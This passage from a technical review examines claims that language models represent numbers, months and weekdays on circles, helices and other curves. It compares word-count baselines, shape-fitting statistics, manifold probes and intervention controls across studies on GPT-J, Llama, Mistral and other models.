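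Whether a spike appears at all can depend on how many numbers the analyst includes. Kantamneni and Tegmark saw a period-2 spike in GPT-J with 360 numbers (roughly 0 to 359), but not with 361. They chose 360 because it has many divisors, and they describe this sensitivity as a limitation.

The spacing of the Fourier frequencies probably accounts for it. A transform of N points measures waves that complete a whole number of cycles in N steps. A wave of period 2 completes 180 cycles in 360 steps, which is one of the measured frequencies. In 361 steps it completes 180.5, exactly halfway between two of them. If a wave misses the nearest measured frequency by δ cycles, the share of its power that appears there is approximately

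[sin(πδ) / (πδ)]²

For period 2, δ = 0.5, so the nearest measured frequency keeps 41% of the power. The rest leaks into other frequencies, which can make a modest spike hard to distinguish from the background. Periods 5 and 10 complete 72.2 and 36.1 cycles, so they keep 88% and 97% of their power. This is consistent with only the period-2 spike disappearing.

The simplest precaution is to use a count that every period of interest divides. Another is to use regression to fit a cosine and sine of the exact period, as in the helix formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept period 2 because their later interventions suggested that GPT-J uses it, and interventions are better evidence than the spectrum.

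### Numbers against random word pieces

The same frequencies could dominate in several models for any large set of tokens, so this agreement doesn't by itself show that the models discovered the same structure. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, tested this with 1,000 randomly chosen word pieces found in all their models' vocabularies.

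One study compared the input embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. For each pair of models, it measured how closely the similarities among tokens in one matched those in the other. The match was closer for numbers than for random tokens in every pair. The 63 strongest Fourier frequencies were also the same in all eight models for numbers, but not for random tokens.

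The figure of 63 needs some care because Štefánik and colleagues chose it as the largest cutoff with perfect agreement. Random pieces also favoured a handful of frequencies, and beyond about 250 frequencies, agreement was higher for them than for numbers. The two findings also overlap, because the power at each frequency depends only on the inner products between embeddings. Models with the same similarities among numbers would therefore agree on the strongest frequencies even if the numbers were listed in a scrambled order.

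Comparing numbers with random word pieces shows that numbers are unusual among tokens, but it cannot show that the models learned arithmetic structure, because random word pieces do not share the numbers' pattern of frequencies in text. Redrawing the numbers in the training text is a much better null for that question.

### How co-occurrence produces a circle

Months need a different baseline. Rounding habits have no counterpart in the calendar, but months that are close together do tend to appear in the same passages. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of month i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which months i and j appear near each other. Karkada and colleagues work with the normalised table

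Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

An entry in the table is zero if two months appear together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they appear together more often. Word2vec approximately learns vectors whose inner products reproduce this table, as far as its number of dimensions allows.

Now suppose the entry for two months depends only on the interval d between them, so that Mᵢⱼ = C(i − j), counted round the year. Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted by one place. Such a matrix is called circulant. Multiply it by a wave that completes k cycles in a year:

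Σⱼ C(i − j) exp(2πikj/12) = λₖ exp(2πiki/12), with λₖ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12)

(The i inside each exponential that multiplies 2π is the imaginary unit, and the other is the month.) The wave comes back unchanged except for the factor λₖ, so it is an eigenvector. Because C is the same forwards and backwards, the cosine and sine with the same k share one eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are positive, PCA on the embeddings therefore gives each month the coordinates

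√λₖ cos(2πki/12), √λₖ sin(2πki/12)

up to a common scale, for each k. For k = 1 these are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order.

Besides symmetry, a prominent circle requires nearby words to appear together more than distant ones. In an invented table for the four seasons, the entries are 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. This gives λ₁ = 1, with two dimensions, and λ₂ = 0.2, with one, so the circle holds 2/2.2, or 91%, of the variance. If every pair of different seasons had the same entry, the table would still be circulant, but λ₁ would equal λ₂ and the circle would hold two thirds of the variance, the chance level for four equidistant points.

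Karkada and colleagues measured these tables in English Wikipedia and found that co-occurrence between months depended mainly on the interval between them, falling off roughly exponentially. The predicted geometry matched both the word embeddings and the activations of Gemma 2 2B. Because "May" is also a verb, its word vector lies off the circle, and the researchers had to leave it out when they chose the plane. A fixed word vector cannot use context to correct this, but in Gemma 2 2B the prompt "The month of the year is May" removes the ambiguity, and the distortion faded as the activations passed through the layers.

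### Removing the months from each other's company

The paper tests whether the circle comes from pairs of months by deleting the data on those pairs. Its abstract describes removing all sentences in which two months appear together, but the experiment instead set every month–month entry in the table to the value it would have if the words were independent, and left the other entries alone. The new 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the correct order, again with May left out of the choice of plane. The inner products between months even came close to the deleted entries.

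Even without the month–month co-occurrence entries, the embedding can recover the order of the months from their co-occurrence with other words. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, while "beach" appears more often with August. Months that are close together have similar patterns of association with thousands of such seasonal words. Karkada and colleagues tested this explanation with a vocabulary of only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again leaving out the month–month entries, and the months still formed a circle. When they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words, the months came out in the wrong order.

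This makes altered text harder to use as a null for months. Deleting the obvious evidence leaves plenty of indirect evidence, so a ring that survives the deletion could still come from co-occurrence alone. Deleting whole sentences would be somewhat stronger, since a sentence about skiing from December to March also links both months to skiing. Replacing every month name in the text with a randomly drawn one would be closer to redrawing the numbers. It would remove the seasonal associations too, while keeping each month's frequency.

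### Chords and stars

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the argument from calendar intervals to other symmetries. A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the twelve rotations of the year. Suppose a group's transformations can turn any word in a family into any other, and that applying the same transformation to two words never changes their entry in M. Storan and colleagues prove that the embeddings then consist of entries from the group's irreducible representations, the smallest sets of matrices from which all its other matrix representations can be built. For rotations of the year, these entries are the cosines and sines above.

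The predicted and actual positions of the months in a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, against 0.35 with shuffled labels. The 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales have a larger symmetry, which includes moving a chord to another key and exchanging major with minor. A table that obeyed this symmetry exactly, with 19 free values instead of 300, accounted for 82% of the variation in the real table. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much. The leading plane of the embeddings showed the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of keys in music theory.

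The third case is stars and constellations, which earlier researchers found arranged on a sphere inside language models. The theory predicts spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere, and these appeared in the expected order in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the average cosine similarity with true sky positions was 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the objects were shuffled.

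The text baseline was weaker and depended heavily on the choice of text. In the Wikipedia sample, the co-occurrence of star names was not detectably related to their positions. Four astronomy books with a total of 131,000 tokens gave a similarity of 0.55, compared with a shuffled average of 0.22. Storan and colleagues had picked those four from 24 books because their counts correlated with positions in the sky, and the shuffles do not seem to repeat that selection, so the comparison favors the books. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would match the model, which makes a statistical origin plausible. Failing to find a shape in one corpus is therefore weak evidence that the model supplied it, because the model probably trained on a much larger amount of relevant text.

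### Maps in fixed word vectors

The most direct use of word embeddings as a control on published claims concerns geographic coordinates and dates. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2's activations to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis on the same places and people, with the same train-test split, but replaced the activations with the average of the fixed embeddings of the words in each name.

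Fixed word vectors gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for Llama-2-7B. Part of the gap arises because places that share a name get the same averaged word vector. Barenholtz therefore also used vectors trained for individual Wikipedia articles, which closed most of the gap.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | Correlation with latitude within countries | R², year of death |
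|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Fixed vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 | 0.82 |

These scores cover only places and people with an article vector. The article vectors have an unfair advantage, since each is already matched to the right place or person and the test items came from the text the vectors were trained on. They still show that fixed associations can support a high R² even when no sentence is processed. This fits with the finding that place coordinates could still be decoded from Pythia-160m when its blocks were random.

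A map can also reach a high R² with only coarse information. Guessing the average position of a place's country gives an R² of about 0.96. Shared vocabulary can supply much of this information. For example, the names of eastern places had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the fit, every representation did worse than guessing that continent's average coordinates. But Llama-2's median error was less than a third of the article vectors', a substantial advantage that comparing R² alone understates.

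### Two readings of the same evidence

Barenholtz argues that such results limit what probing can prove. If counts alone contain a shape, a model that predicts text well is likely to have it too, whether or not any later layer uses it. We therefore learn a lot about the text by finding the shape, but little about the model's computation. Fu and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the LSTM, that "visible structure in representations does not guarantee functional organization".

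Karkada and colleagues think the same origin helps explain how models learn. A language model can learn the calendar only from text, where information about the order of the months is spread across thousands of words about weather, holidays and sport. Learning that order could consist of condensing those associations into a circle. They also suggest that a colour wheel learned from text is a form of perceptual grounding. On this view, finding the circle of months in word2vec shows that a simple model can learn the concept too.

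The two readings mostly address different questions, and the second is more convincing for months than for number spikes. The associations behind the month circle contain the order of the months, so that order can be recovered from a model that has the circle. A spike that survives when every number in the text is redrawn reflects only how often round numbers appear, so it would be a mistake to call it a concept of evenness or of the last digit, even if the plot is clear.

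A large model's margin over the best text baseline is the useful measure of what the model adds. Examples are the transformer's κ of 85 against word2vec's 29, the correction of "May", and Llama-2's more precise map.

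## Rival shapes, held-out values and the gaps between points

An apparent ring of weekdays may outperform controls based on shuffled labels, untrained networks and word counts and still not be a circle, because a line, an arch or a spiral through ordered data could pass the same tests. To show that a circle describes the data better, an analyst has to fit other shapes of similar flexibility and compare how well each shape predicts values left out of the fit.

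### The helix against other curves

Kantamneni and Tegmark made this comparison for numbers in GPT-J. As in their shuffled control, they patched in an approximation of the activation for a number a and measured the rise in the logit, or raw score, of the correct answer for a. They compared the helix, which has a line and four circles, with the four circles alone, a polynomial of degree nine and the first nine principal components of the real activation. They then repeated the test on five other tasks. The table gives the gain for each fit at its best layer.

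| Task | Helix | Circles | PCA | Polynomial | Real activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| a mod 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

PCA is a strong baseline because its first nine components keep more of the variation in the activations than any other nine directions. The helix therefore cannot reproduce the activations more closely than PCA, yet it raised the logit more on addition and subtraction. It must keep the parts of the activations that matter for these tasks and drop larger parts that matter less.

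The polynomial is a weaker rival because it cannot follow the last digit. A polynomial of degree nine can change direction at most eight times, whereas a wave with period 10 does so about 20 times between 0 and 99. The polynomial's low score on addition therefore mainly shows that the last digit matters, and doesn't show that the digits lie on circles. A closer rival would keep the form of the helix and change its periods, for example to 3, 7, 9 and 100.

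Dropping the line lowers the result only slightly, from 7.21 to 6.83, but this is weaker evidence about the shape than it seems. Over the numbers 0 to 99, the line and the sine with period 100 have a correlation of −0.78, so the circles can account for about 61% of the line's variance. Distances are better evidence that the curve is open. In GPT-J, the distance between two numbers keeps growing as the gap between them widens, though more and more slowly. On a closed circle with period 100, the distance would shrink again once the gap passed 50.

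The helix scored below PCA on three of the six tasks. On division by 5 the polynomial did as well as the helix, so the periodic terms gave no advantage there. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J uses a helix for addition and may use additional structure for other tasks. The parity result is hard to interpret because no polynomial of degree nine can alternate between odd and even numbers, yet this one achieved 0.88 of a possible 0.98. The measure counts only the rise in the correct answer's logit, so a patch that raised both 0 and 1 would also score well.

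### Numbers left out of the fit

The same authors fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in its approximations for the other 20%. The helix and the circles still beat PCA. If every number had its own random direction, a fit to some numbers would contain almost no information about the held-out ones, so this result is good evidence that the numbers share a structure.

A random split is still a fairly easy test. When 33 is held out, the training set usually still contains 32, 34, 23 and 43. Even if a model gave each final digit its own random direction, the helix could predict much of the activation for 33 from other numbers ending in 3.

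Kantamneni and Tegmark also left out a whole final digit. They fitted a helix to all the numbers that do not end in 3, then projected 3, 13, …, 93 into its space. Each number landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95, and they took this as evidence of a true curved manifold. But this helix had only one period, 100, so the test checks a number's approximate size, not its last digit. Repeating it with the period-10 circle would be equivalent to leaving Sunday out of a circle of weekdays. If the digits lie in order round that circle, a fit to the other numbers should place those ending in 3 between those ending in 2 and those ending in 4.

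### Seven shapes and one stress score

Tiblias and colleagues turned the comparison of shapes into a general procedure, supervised multidimensional scaling. Ideally, its linear map W would make the distances between activations match the distances d on a proposed shape by minimising

L = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)²

over all pairs of activations. Solving this directly is expensive, so Tiblias and colleagues first calculate each label's position on the shape by classical multidimensional scaling, then fit W by regression with a small penalty on large weights. They used three dimensions and scored each fit by −log S on held-out sentences, where higher is better.

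The table lists their seven shapes, with scores for four tasks in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Here g is the gap between two labels, G is the gap between their logarithms and M is the largest label.

| Shape | Distance d | Dates | Events, 1900–2000 | Durations | Seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | g | 1.85 | 1.81 | 1.87 | 6.31 |
| Logarithmic line | G | 1.23 | 1.74 | 2.94 | 6.23 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πg/2) | 2.15 | 1.99 | 2.10 | 6.55 |
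| Logarithmic semicircle | 2 sin(πG/2) | 1.96 | 1.92 | 2.35 | 6.43 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π min(g, 1 − g)) | 2.27 | 1.71 | 1.87 | 6.52 |
| Circle measured in steps | min(g, M + 1 − g) | 2.21 | 1.78 | 1.73 | 2.92 |
| Clusters | 0 if equal, otherwise 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 6.85 |

In the smaller instruction-tuned models, circles fit best for dates and times of day, clusters for seasons and parts of the day, logarithmic lines for durations and frequencies, and a semicircle for historical events. Some of these shapes had a clear lead, such as the logarithmic line on durations, whose lead of 0.59 means its stress is little more than half the runner-up's. But Tiblias and colleagues warn that the durations in their prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically, which may have produced this result.

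Other wins are narrow. On dates, the circle's stress was 0.104, against 0.110 for the circle measured in steps and 0.117 for the semicircle. The team ran ten-fold cross-validation five times, then used two tests to compare such close scores. The Friedman test ranks the shapes on every split and checks whether their average ranks differ more than they would if all the shapes fitted equally well. The Nemenyi test then identifies the pairs whose average ranks differ by more than a critical amount. For most tasks, it found no significant difference between the winner and the shapes ranked second to fourth.

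The team then drew 500 bootstrap samples by sampling the activations with replacement, and scored the shapes on the activations left out of each sample. This time the winner differed significantly from every rival on all tasks but one. But the critical difference shrinks as the number of resamples grows, even though no new activations enter the data. For seven shapes and a threshold of 0.05, it is 1.27 ranks with 50 splits, 0.40 with 500 and 0.09 with 10,000. The bootstrap therefore shows that the ranking is stable for these activations, but it can't show that a lead of 0.006 in stress reflects the model's geometry.

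### Why stress values are not comparable across shapes

Different shapes have different chance levels. For points scattered at random, the calculation that gave scores of 0.55 for a line and 1.01 for a circle gives 0.83 for a semicircle, so the circle leads the semicircle by 0.18 by chance. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its lead on dates was only 0.12. The circle may still be right, since chance levels matter less when the fit is good, but this lead alone can't establish that 31 December lies next to 1 January, which is the main difference between the two shapes. Tiblias and colleagues calculated shuffled scores only for the winning shapes, and calculating them for every shape would make the comparison fairer.

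Shapes also differ in the best score they can reach. The circle measured in steps puts neighbouring seasons 1 apart and opposite seasons 2 apart. No four points satisfy this, because a season at distance 1 from two opposite seasons would have to lie exactly halfway between them, and both of the other seasons would then occupy the same spot. Classical scaling settles for a square with neighbours √2 apart, which gives

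S = 2(√2 − 1)² / (1² + 1² + 2²) = 0.057

and a score of 2.86. The seven models in the bootstrap scored between 2.83 and 3.05 for this shape on seasons. The formula for the distance accounts for almost all of that score, and the models for almost none.

The other six shapes scored above 6 on seasons for the opposite reason. A linear map can send four distinct clusters to any four positions in three dimensions, just as a probe can fit seven weekdays to any order. Every attainable shape then fits almost perfectly, and the ranking probably depends on how strongly each map amplifies the remaining noise. This problem affects all the tasks with four labels, but Tiblias and colleagues recognise it only for the task with two, cold and warm months, where six of the seven shapes had identical scores to three decimal places.

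Clusters have the opposite problem when there are many labels, because at most four points can be equally far apart in three dimensions. For seven equidistant weekdays, classical scaling in three dimensions keeps half of the squared distance on average. The stress is then at least (1 − √0.5)², or 0.086, so the score can't exceed 2.46, while a perfect circle has no such limit. Low cluster scores for dates and durations are therefore weak evidence against separate, unordered states.

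Some shapes are also hard to tell apart because one contains a close copy of the other. If labels lie evenly along a perfect semicircle, the semicircle's horizontal coordinate predicts their position on a line with an R² of 96/π⁴, or 0.986. The line would have a stress of 0.014, far below the 0.1 to 0.2 of the real fits to dates and events. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that models may hold several valid shapes at once, in which case looking for a single best shape would be a mistake.

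### Letting the data choose the curve

A list of candidates can only return shapes that someone thought of. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, learns the curve from the activations instead. An ordinary probe predicts a fixed target, such as the year. His Manifold Probe searches for functions f of the year that a linear probe can predict well, by minimising

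Σ (f(zᵢ) − wᵀxᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz

where zᵢ is the year for activation xᵢ. The last term penalises functions that bend sharply, and the data determine the strength of both penalties. The function must have a mean of zero and a variance of one, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect solution. Each later function must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A second regression finds the direction in activation space that goes with each function, and together they trace out the curve.

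Modell applied the probe to Llama-2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the United States. He fitted the curve or surface to half of each set and calculated R² on the other half, so an extra bend raised the score only if it also fitted new items. He stopped adding functions when the test R² remained below zero. For time, the most predictable function at every layer was almost the year itself, so a straight line captures the main trend. But further functions were predictable too. After a rotation that concentrates each function on one stretch of time, five functions had test R² values between 0.34 and 0.44 and roughly separated the decades. For places, the most predictable function had a higher R² than latitude or longitude, and many of the rotated functions picked out individual states.

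The held-out half contains new songs and places but hardly any new years, because the nearly 30,000 works span only 70 years. A high test R² therefore shows that the probe can date an unfamiliar song, but it doesn't show that the probe's curve passes through the right place for a year missing from the training data. Leaving all works from one year, such as 1983, out of training would test this. The penalty on bending also guarantees a fairly smooth curve between years, even if the model's activations don't vary smoothly there.

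Modell also found that adding vectors from a three-dimensional version of the curve to activations could shift the model's answers towards a chosen release year. The effect depended heavily on the layer and target year, and disappeared by layer 20. He notes that the method may need tens of thousands of examples for a large model unless PCA first reduces the dimensions. It therefore suits years and places better than the seven weekdays.

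### Two arguments for a continuous week

Every curve discussed so far passes through regions with no data. This matters a lot for weekdays, because there are only seven values and almost all of the curve lies between them.

Engels and colleagues noted that the days in their plots clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with gaps between them. Their evidence for continuity came from layer 30 of Mistral 7B, where "very early" and "morning" moved each day towards the previous one, and "very late" and "evening" moved it towards the next. They also moved activations to points at 21 distances from the circle's centre and 100 angles, and found that the angle largely determined which day the model ranked highest. This supports an encoding by angle but doesn't show that the model's variable is continuous, because the highest-ranked day has to jump from one name to the next either way.

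The second argument comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the seven averages. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities, after taking square roots so that straight-line distances between points reflect how much the distributions differ.

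Distances along the two curves matched closely. For weekdays the correlation was 0.99, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between activations. The figures were 0.89 and 0.53 for months, 0.999 and 0.71 for letters, and 0.999 and 0.36 for ages. Moving activations from one day to another in 50 steps shifted probability through the days in order when the path followed the curve, but made it jump between non-neighbouring days when the path was straight.

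The correlations would be high even without a meaningful curve. If the seven averages were equidistant, with no order at all, a curve drawn through them in calendar order would still have seven arcs of about equal length, so the distance along it would be proportional to the number of steps between two days. The seven output distributions are also nearly equidistant, because the model puts most of the probability on one day. Two curves through unordered points could therefore match almost perfectly, as long as the analyst uses the same order for both. Straight-line distances do not have this problem, so the 0.89 for weekdays is evidence of order, and the 0.36 for ages suggests that the 0.999 is largely due to how the curve was drawn.

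The ordered transitions have a similar explanation. A curve from Tuesday to Friday passes through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday by construction, so the model should be more likely to output those days along the way. A chain of straight segments through the same averages would produce the same order. It would be a better rival than a single straight line, because it differs from the curve only between the averages.

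### Seven dips in sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues tested the gaps directly. They drew the same kind of smooth curve through their seven weekday centroids in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, then moved the activation on the weekday token around this ring in equal steps and measured how the rest of the network responded. Earlier research had found that activations from ordinary text often lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect downstream, and that the regions between plateaus are much more sensitive. On a continuous ring, equal steps should have roughly equal effects.

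Moving the activation at layer 2 of Llama hardly changed the output near each day but changed it quickly between days. This contrast grew through the later layers, so it did not arise only where the model chooses its next word.

They also calculated the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each coordinate of a late activation changes with each coordinate of the layer-2 activation. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures sensitivity across all directions. They evaluated it at 56 angles and 17 distances from the ring's centre. In Llama, sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday, which extended inwards and outwards like spokes.

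The size of the effect depends on the model and on the direction of the change. The table shows how many times more sensitive the late activation was at points between days than at the days themselves.

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the space of the centroids | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
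| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In the two bigger models, the contrast is large for movement along the ring and modest for movement in the other directions. There is no contrast in GPT-2 XL.

The seven minima might come from the seven weekday names in the vocabulary. As the activation approaches Tuesday, the logit of "Tuesday" rises, which could create a sevenfold pattern by itself. Gupta and colleagues therefore removed 14 tokens from the output, each weekday with and without a leading space, and recalculated the probabilities. The overall signal became much weaker, but seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 tokens showed the same pattern. Each weekday's logit changed most near its own day and did not peak seven times. The tokens that did peak seven times were unrelated to weekdays, and their output vectors were no more similar to those of weekdays than random tokens'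 were.

These controls make a pure vocabulary effect unlikely, but the plateaus could also arise if a model stores a continuous variable at layer 2 and later rounds it to the nearest day. Because each weekday is a single token in these models, its activation at layer 2 probably still depends mostly on which of the seven names it is. The sensitivity results show that the later layers treat the ring as seven regions, but whether anything meaningful lies between those regions depends on which activations occur in practice.

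### Looking for activations between the days

Gupta and colleagues tried three kinds of input that might fill the gaps. The first was clock time, in prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 different hours. If the ring represented continuous time, a full day would cover about 51°, and an hour just after midnight would lie about 26° before the middle of its day. The largest observed shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring.

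The small shifts went in the direction that Engels and colleagues had reported, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next. But phrases such as "very rainy" shift the days about as far, so a shift of a few degrees need not have anything to do with time. This control does not fully explain why the shifts go in a consistent direction, since there is no reason to expect that of unrelated phrases.

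A further experiment tested this with 84 prompts that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The team calculated the average hour that the model predicted. If the ring is a continuous clock, moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day should change the time by 12 hours. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute, and a random change of equal size had an equally negligible effect. The team also took the direction that separates "late" from "early" prompts and removed its component along the ring. A change of the same size along this direction moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the model does represent time of day, but in a different direction.

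The second possibility was that a point between Monday and Tuesday represents doubt about which of the two days an event falls on. The team wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", covering all pairs of days and five levels of confidence, and recorded the activation on the final full stop. As the two days became equally likely, the activations stayed near one of the two spokes and moved towards the centre. For pairs of days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 ring radii, but the angle to the nearest spoke barely changed.

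Five other ways of expressing doubt, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern. But for neighbouring days, the two clusters were too close to separate cleanly. The experiment also shows that centroids can mislead. If half of the activations lie near Monday and half near Wednesday, their average lies near Tuesday, where there may be no activations.

The third test used ordinary web text, in case the gaps represent something nobody had considered. For each of 32,799 held-out excerpts ending in a weekday, the team replaced that day with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This removes any shift the preceding words cause in all seven days. It would not remove a rotation round the ring, because turning seven points about their centre leaves their average unchanged. The scatter within each weekday fell from 0.65 to 0.23 ring radii, and seven separate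 clusters appeared. If the remaining scatter is similar in both directions, the midpoint between two neighbouring days is nearly three standard deviations from either, so few activations should fall there.

Natural text is a weaker test for time of day than for other concepts. English usually puts the time of day after the weekday, as in "Monday evening", and these models process text from left to right, so the activation on "Monday" cannot reflect a word that comes later. Gupta and colleagues found the ring much harder to detect on the tokens after the weekday, where its radius was about a tenth as large.

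### How far the two findings conflict

Wurgaft and colleagues changed the activation that holds the answer, at layer 28 of 32, just before the model produces a weekday. Gupta and colleagues changed the activation on the day named in the sentence, at layer 2. When Gupta and colleagues used the earlier study's arithmetic prompts, they got both results from one model, with steps for the named day at layer 2 and a smooth change for the answer at layer 28.

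Few layers remain after layer 28, so the logits follow the activation fairly directly. Moving the activation from one answer to the next therefore blends two sets of logits, and the probabilities change smoothly even if the model has only seven separate states. This makes smooth output after a late intervention poor evidence for a continuous ring. The seven-state account explains both results, but a continuous variable that later layers round to the nearest day would explain much of the same behaviour.

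Gupta and colleagues regard the circular arrangement as real and possibly a product of word statistics. They list several limits to their case. The higher sensitivity between days might be specific to the kind of curve they drew. The weekday tokens account for a substantial part of the pattern, but not all of it. Researchers do not yet know what causes the plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably marks the activations that ordinary text produces. Weekdays are also a single concept with seven names, which makes separate states more likely from the start.

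Their results therefore shouldn't be extended to every reported curve. They propose testing colour next because it varies continuously. The number helix also needs a test between its points, since Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted and tested it only on whole numbers. Placing a missing 93 between 89 and 95 shows that the curve can predict another whole number, but not whether the model would treat a point halfway between 34 and 35 as 34.5.

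## Random subspaces and other controls for interventions

A curve can predict held-out values accurately even if the model does not use it. To test whether a model uses a weekday circle, researchers move the activation for "Monday" to Friday's place on the circle, run the remaining layers, and check whether the model answers as if the prompt had named Friday. This intervention needs a null because any large enough change to an activation alters the output.

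The outcome a researcher measures determines part of the null. An intervention that only scrambles the model's answer will produce a given day of the week about one time in seven, so damage alone can't explain an intervention that reliably produces whichever day the researcher chose. A drop in accuracy is weaker evidence, because any kind of damage lowers accuracy.

### Why a random subspace is nearly always harmless

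A common control repeats the intervention in a random subspace with as many dimensions as the claimed one. Let the columns of the d × k matrix R be k perpendicular unit vectors that span a randomly oriented subspace of the d-dimensional activation space. The part of a vector x inside the subspace has squared length ‖Rᵀx‖². Random orientation favours no direction, so the average of RRᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Its trace is k, which makes the multiple k/d:

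average ‖Rᵀx‖² = (k/d) ‖x‖²

The result is the same if the subspace is fixed and x is isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction.

In the 4,096 dimensions of Mistral 7B, a random plane contains on average 0.05% of the squared distance between the activations for two days. If the ring's plane holds 60% of the variance between days, it contains 60% of that squared distance, averaged over all pairs of days. Swapping one day for another within the ring's plane therefore moves the activation about 35 times as far as the same swap within a random plane. The random swap would almost certainly leave the answer unchanged, whether or not the model used the circular arrangement.

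### What a fair control has to match

Matching the number of dimensions is therefore not enough. A control can also match how far the intervention moves the activations, how much variation it removes, or how natural the resulting activations are.

| Matched property | How to build the control | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension | Use k random directions | The size of the change |
| Vector length | Add a random vector as long as the real change | How natural the result is |
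| Variance removed | Erase other directions with the same total variance | Whether those directions also carry the concept |
| Natural activations | Swap in the value of an unrelated concept from real text | The size of the change |

When an intervention adds a vector, the easiest property to match in a random control is the vector's length. Gupta and colleagues matched length when they tested whether moving around the weekday ring changed the hour that a model predicted. But adding a random vector of that length usually produces an activation unlike any that text produces. Any damage to the output may then occur because the activation is so unusual, and if the output doesn't change, it may be because most directions have little effect on later layers.

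Variance is harder to match. A random subspace needs about 60% of all the dimensions, or 2,458 of Mistral's 4,096, to remove 60% of the variance, and it would also remove about 60% of the ring. A better control uses directions from the space in which the prompts vary. A random plane within the six dimensions of the weekday centroids contains on average a third of the variance and a third of the ring, so it is a demanding control. The four dimensions at right angles to the ring avoid this overlap, but in the example they hold only 40% of the variance, so they cannot match the 60% in the ring's plane.

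### Writing a new day onto the circle

Engels and colleagues intervened on the token for the day or month in arithmetic prompts. Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143, respectively. They used every problem, including those the models got wrong, and replaced each starting day with each of the other six and each starting month with each of the other eleven, for a total of 294 weekday and 1,584 month interventions per model and layer.

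They did not copy an activation from another prompt. They calculated the new day's point on an ideal circle and wrote it into the activation, using the probe P and the projection W onto five principal components:

x* = x̄ + Wᵀ P⁺ (circle(α′) − P W x̄)

Here x̄ is the average activation over all the prompts, α′ is the new day, and P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which converts a point on the circle back into the five components. (The published formula subtracts x̄ without projecting it, but the dimensions match only with the projection.) The intervention sets everything outside the circle's plane to its average, because the original day might also be encoded there and the model could use that copy instead. The experiment tests whether the circle is sufficient to convey the day. Testing whether it is necessary would require erasing the circle and leaving the rest unchanged.

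The score was the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer for the new day, so a negative score means that the model preferred the new answer. Engels and colleagues compared the circle with three baselines:

- Replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that named the new day served as an upper bound. In early layers, the circle had almost the same effect.
- Replacing only the top five principal components, and leaving the rest unchanged, usually had less effect than the circle.
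- Replacing the whole activation with the average over prompts showed the effect of erasing the day.

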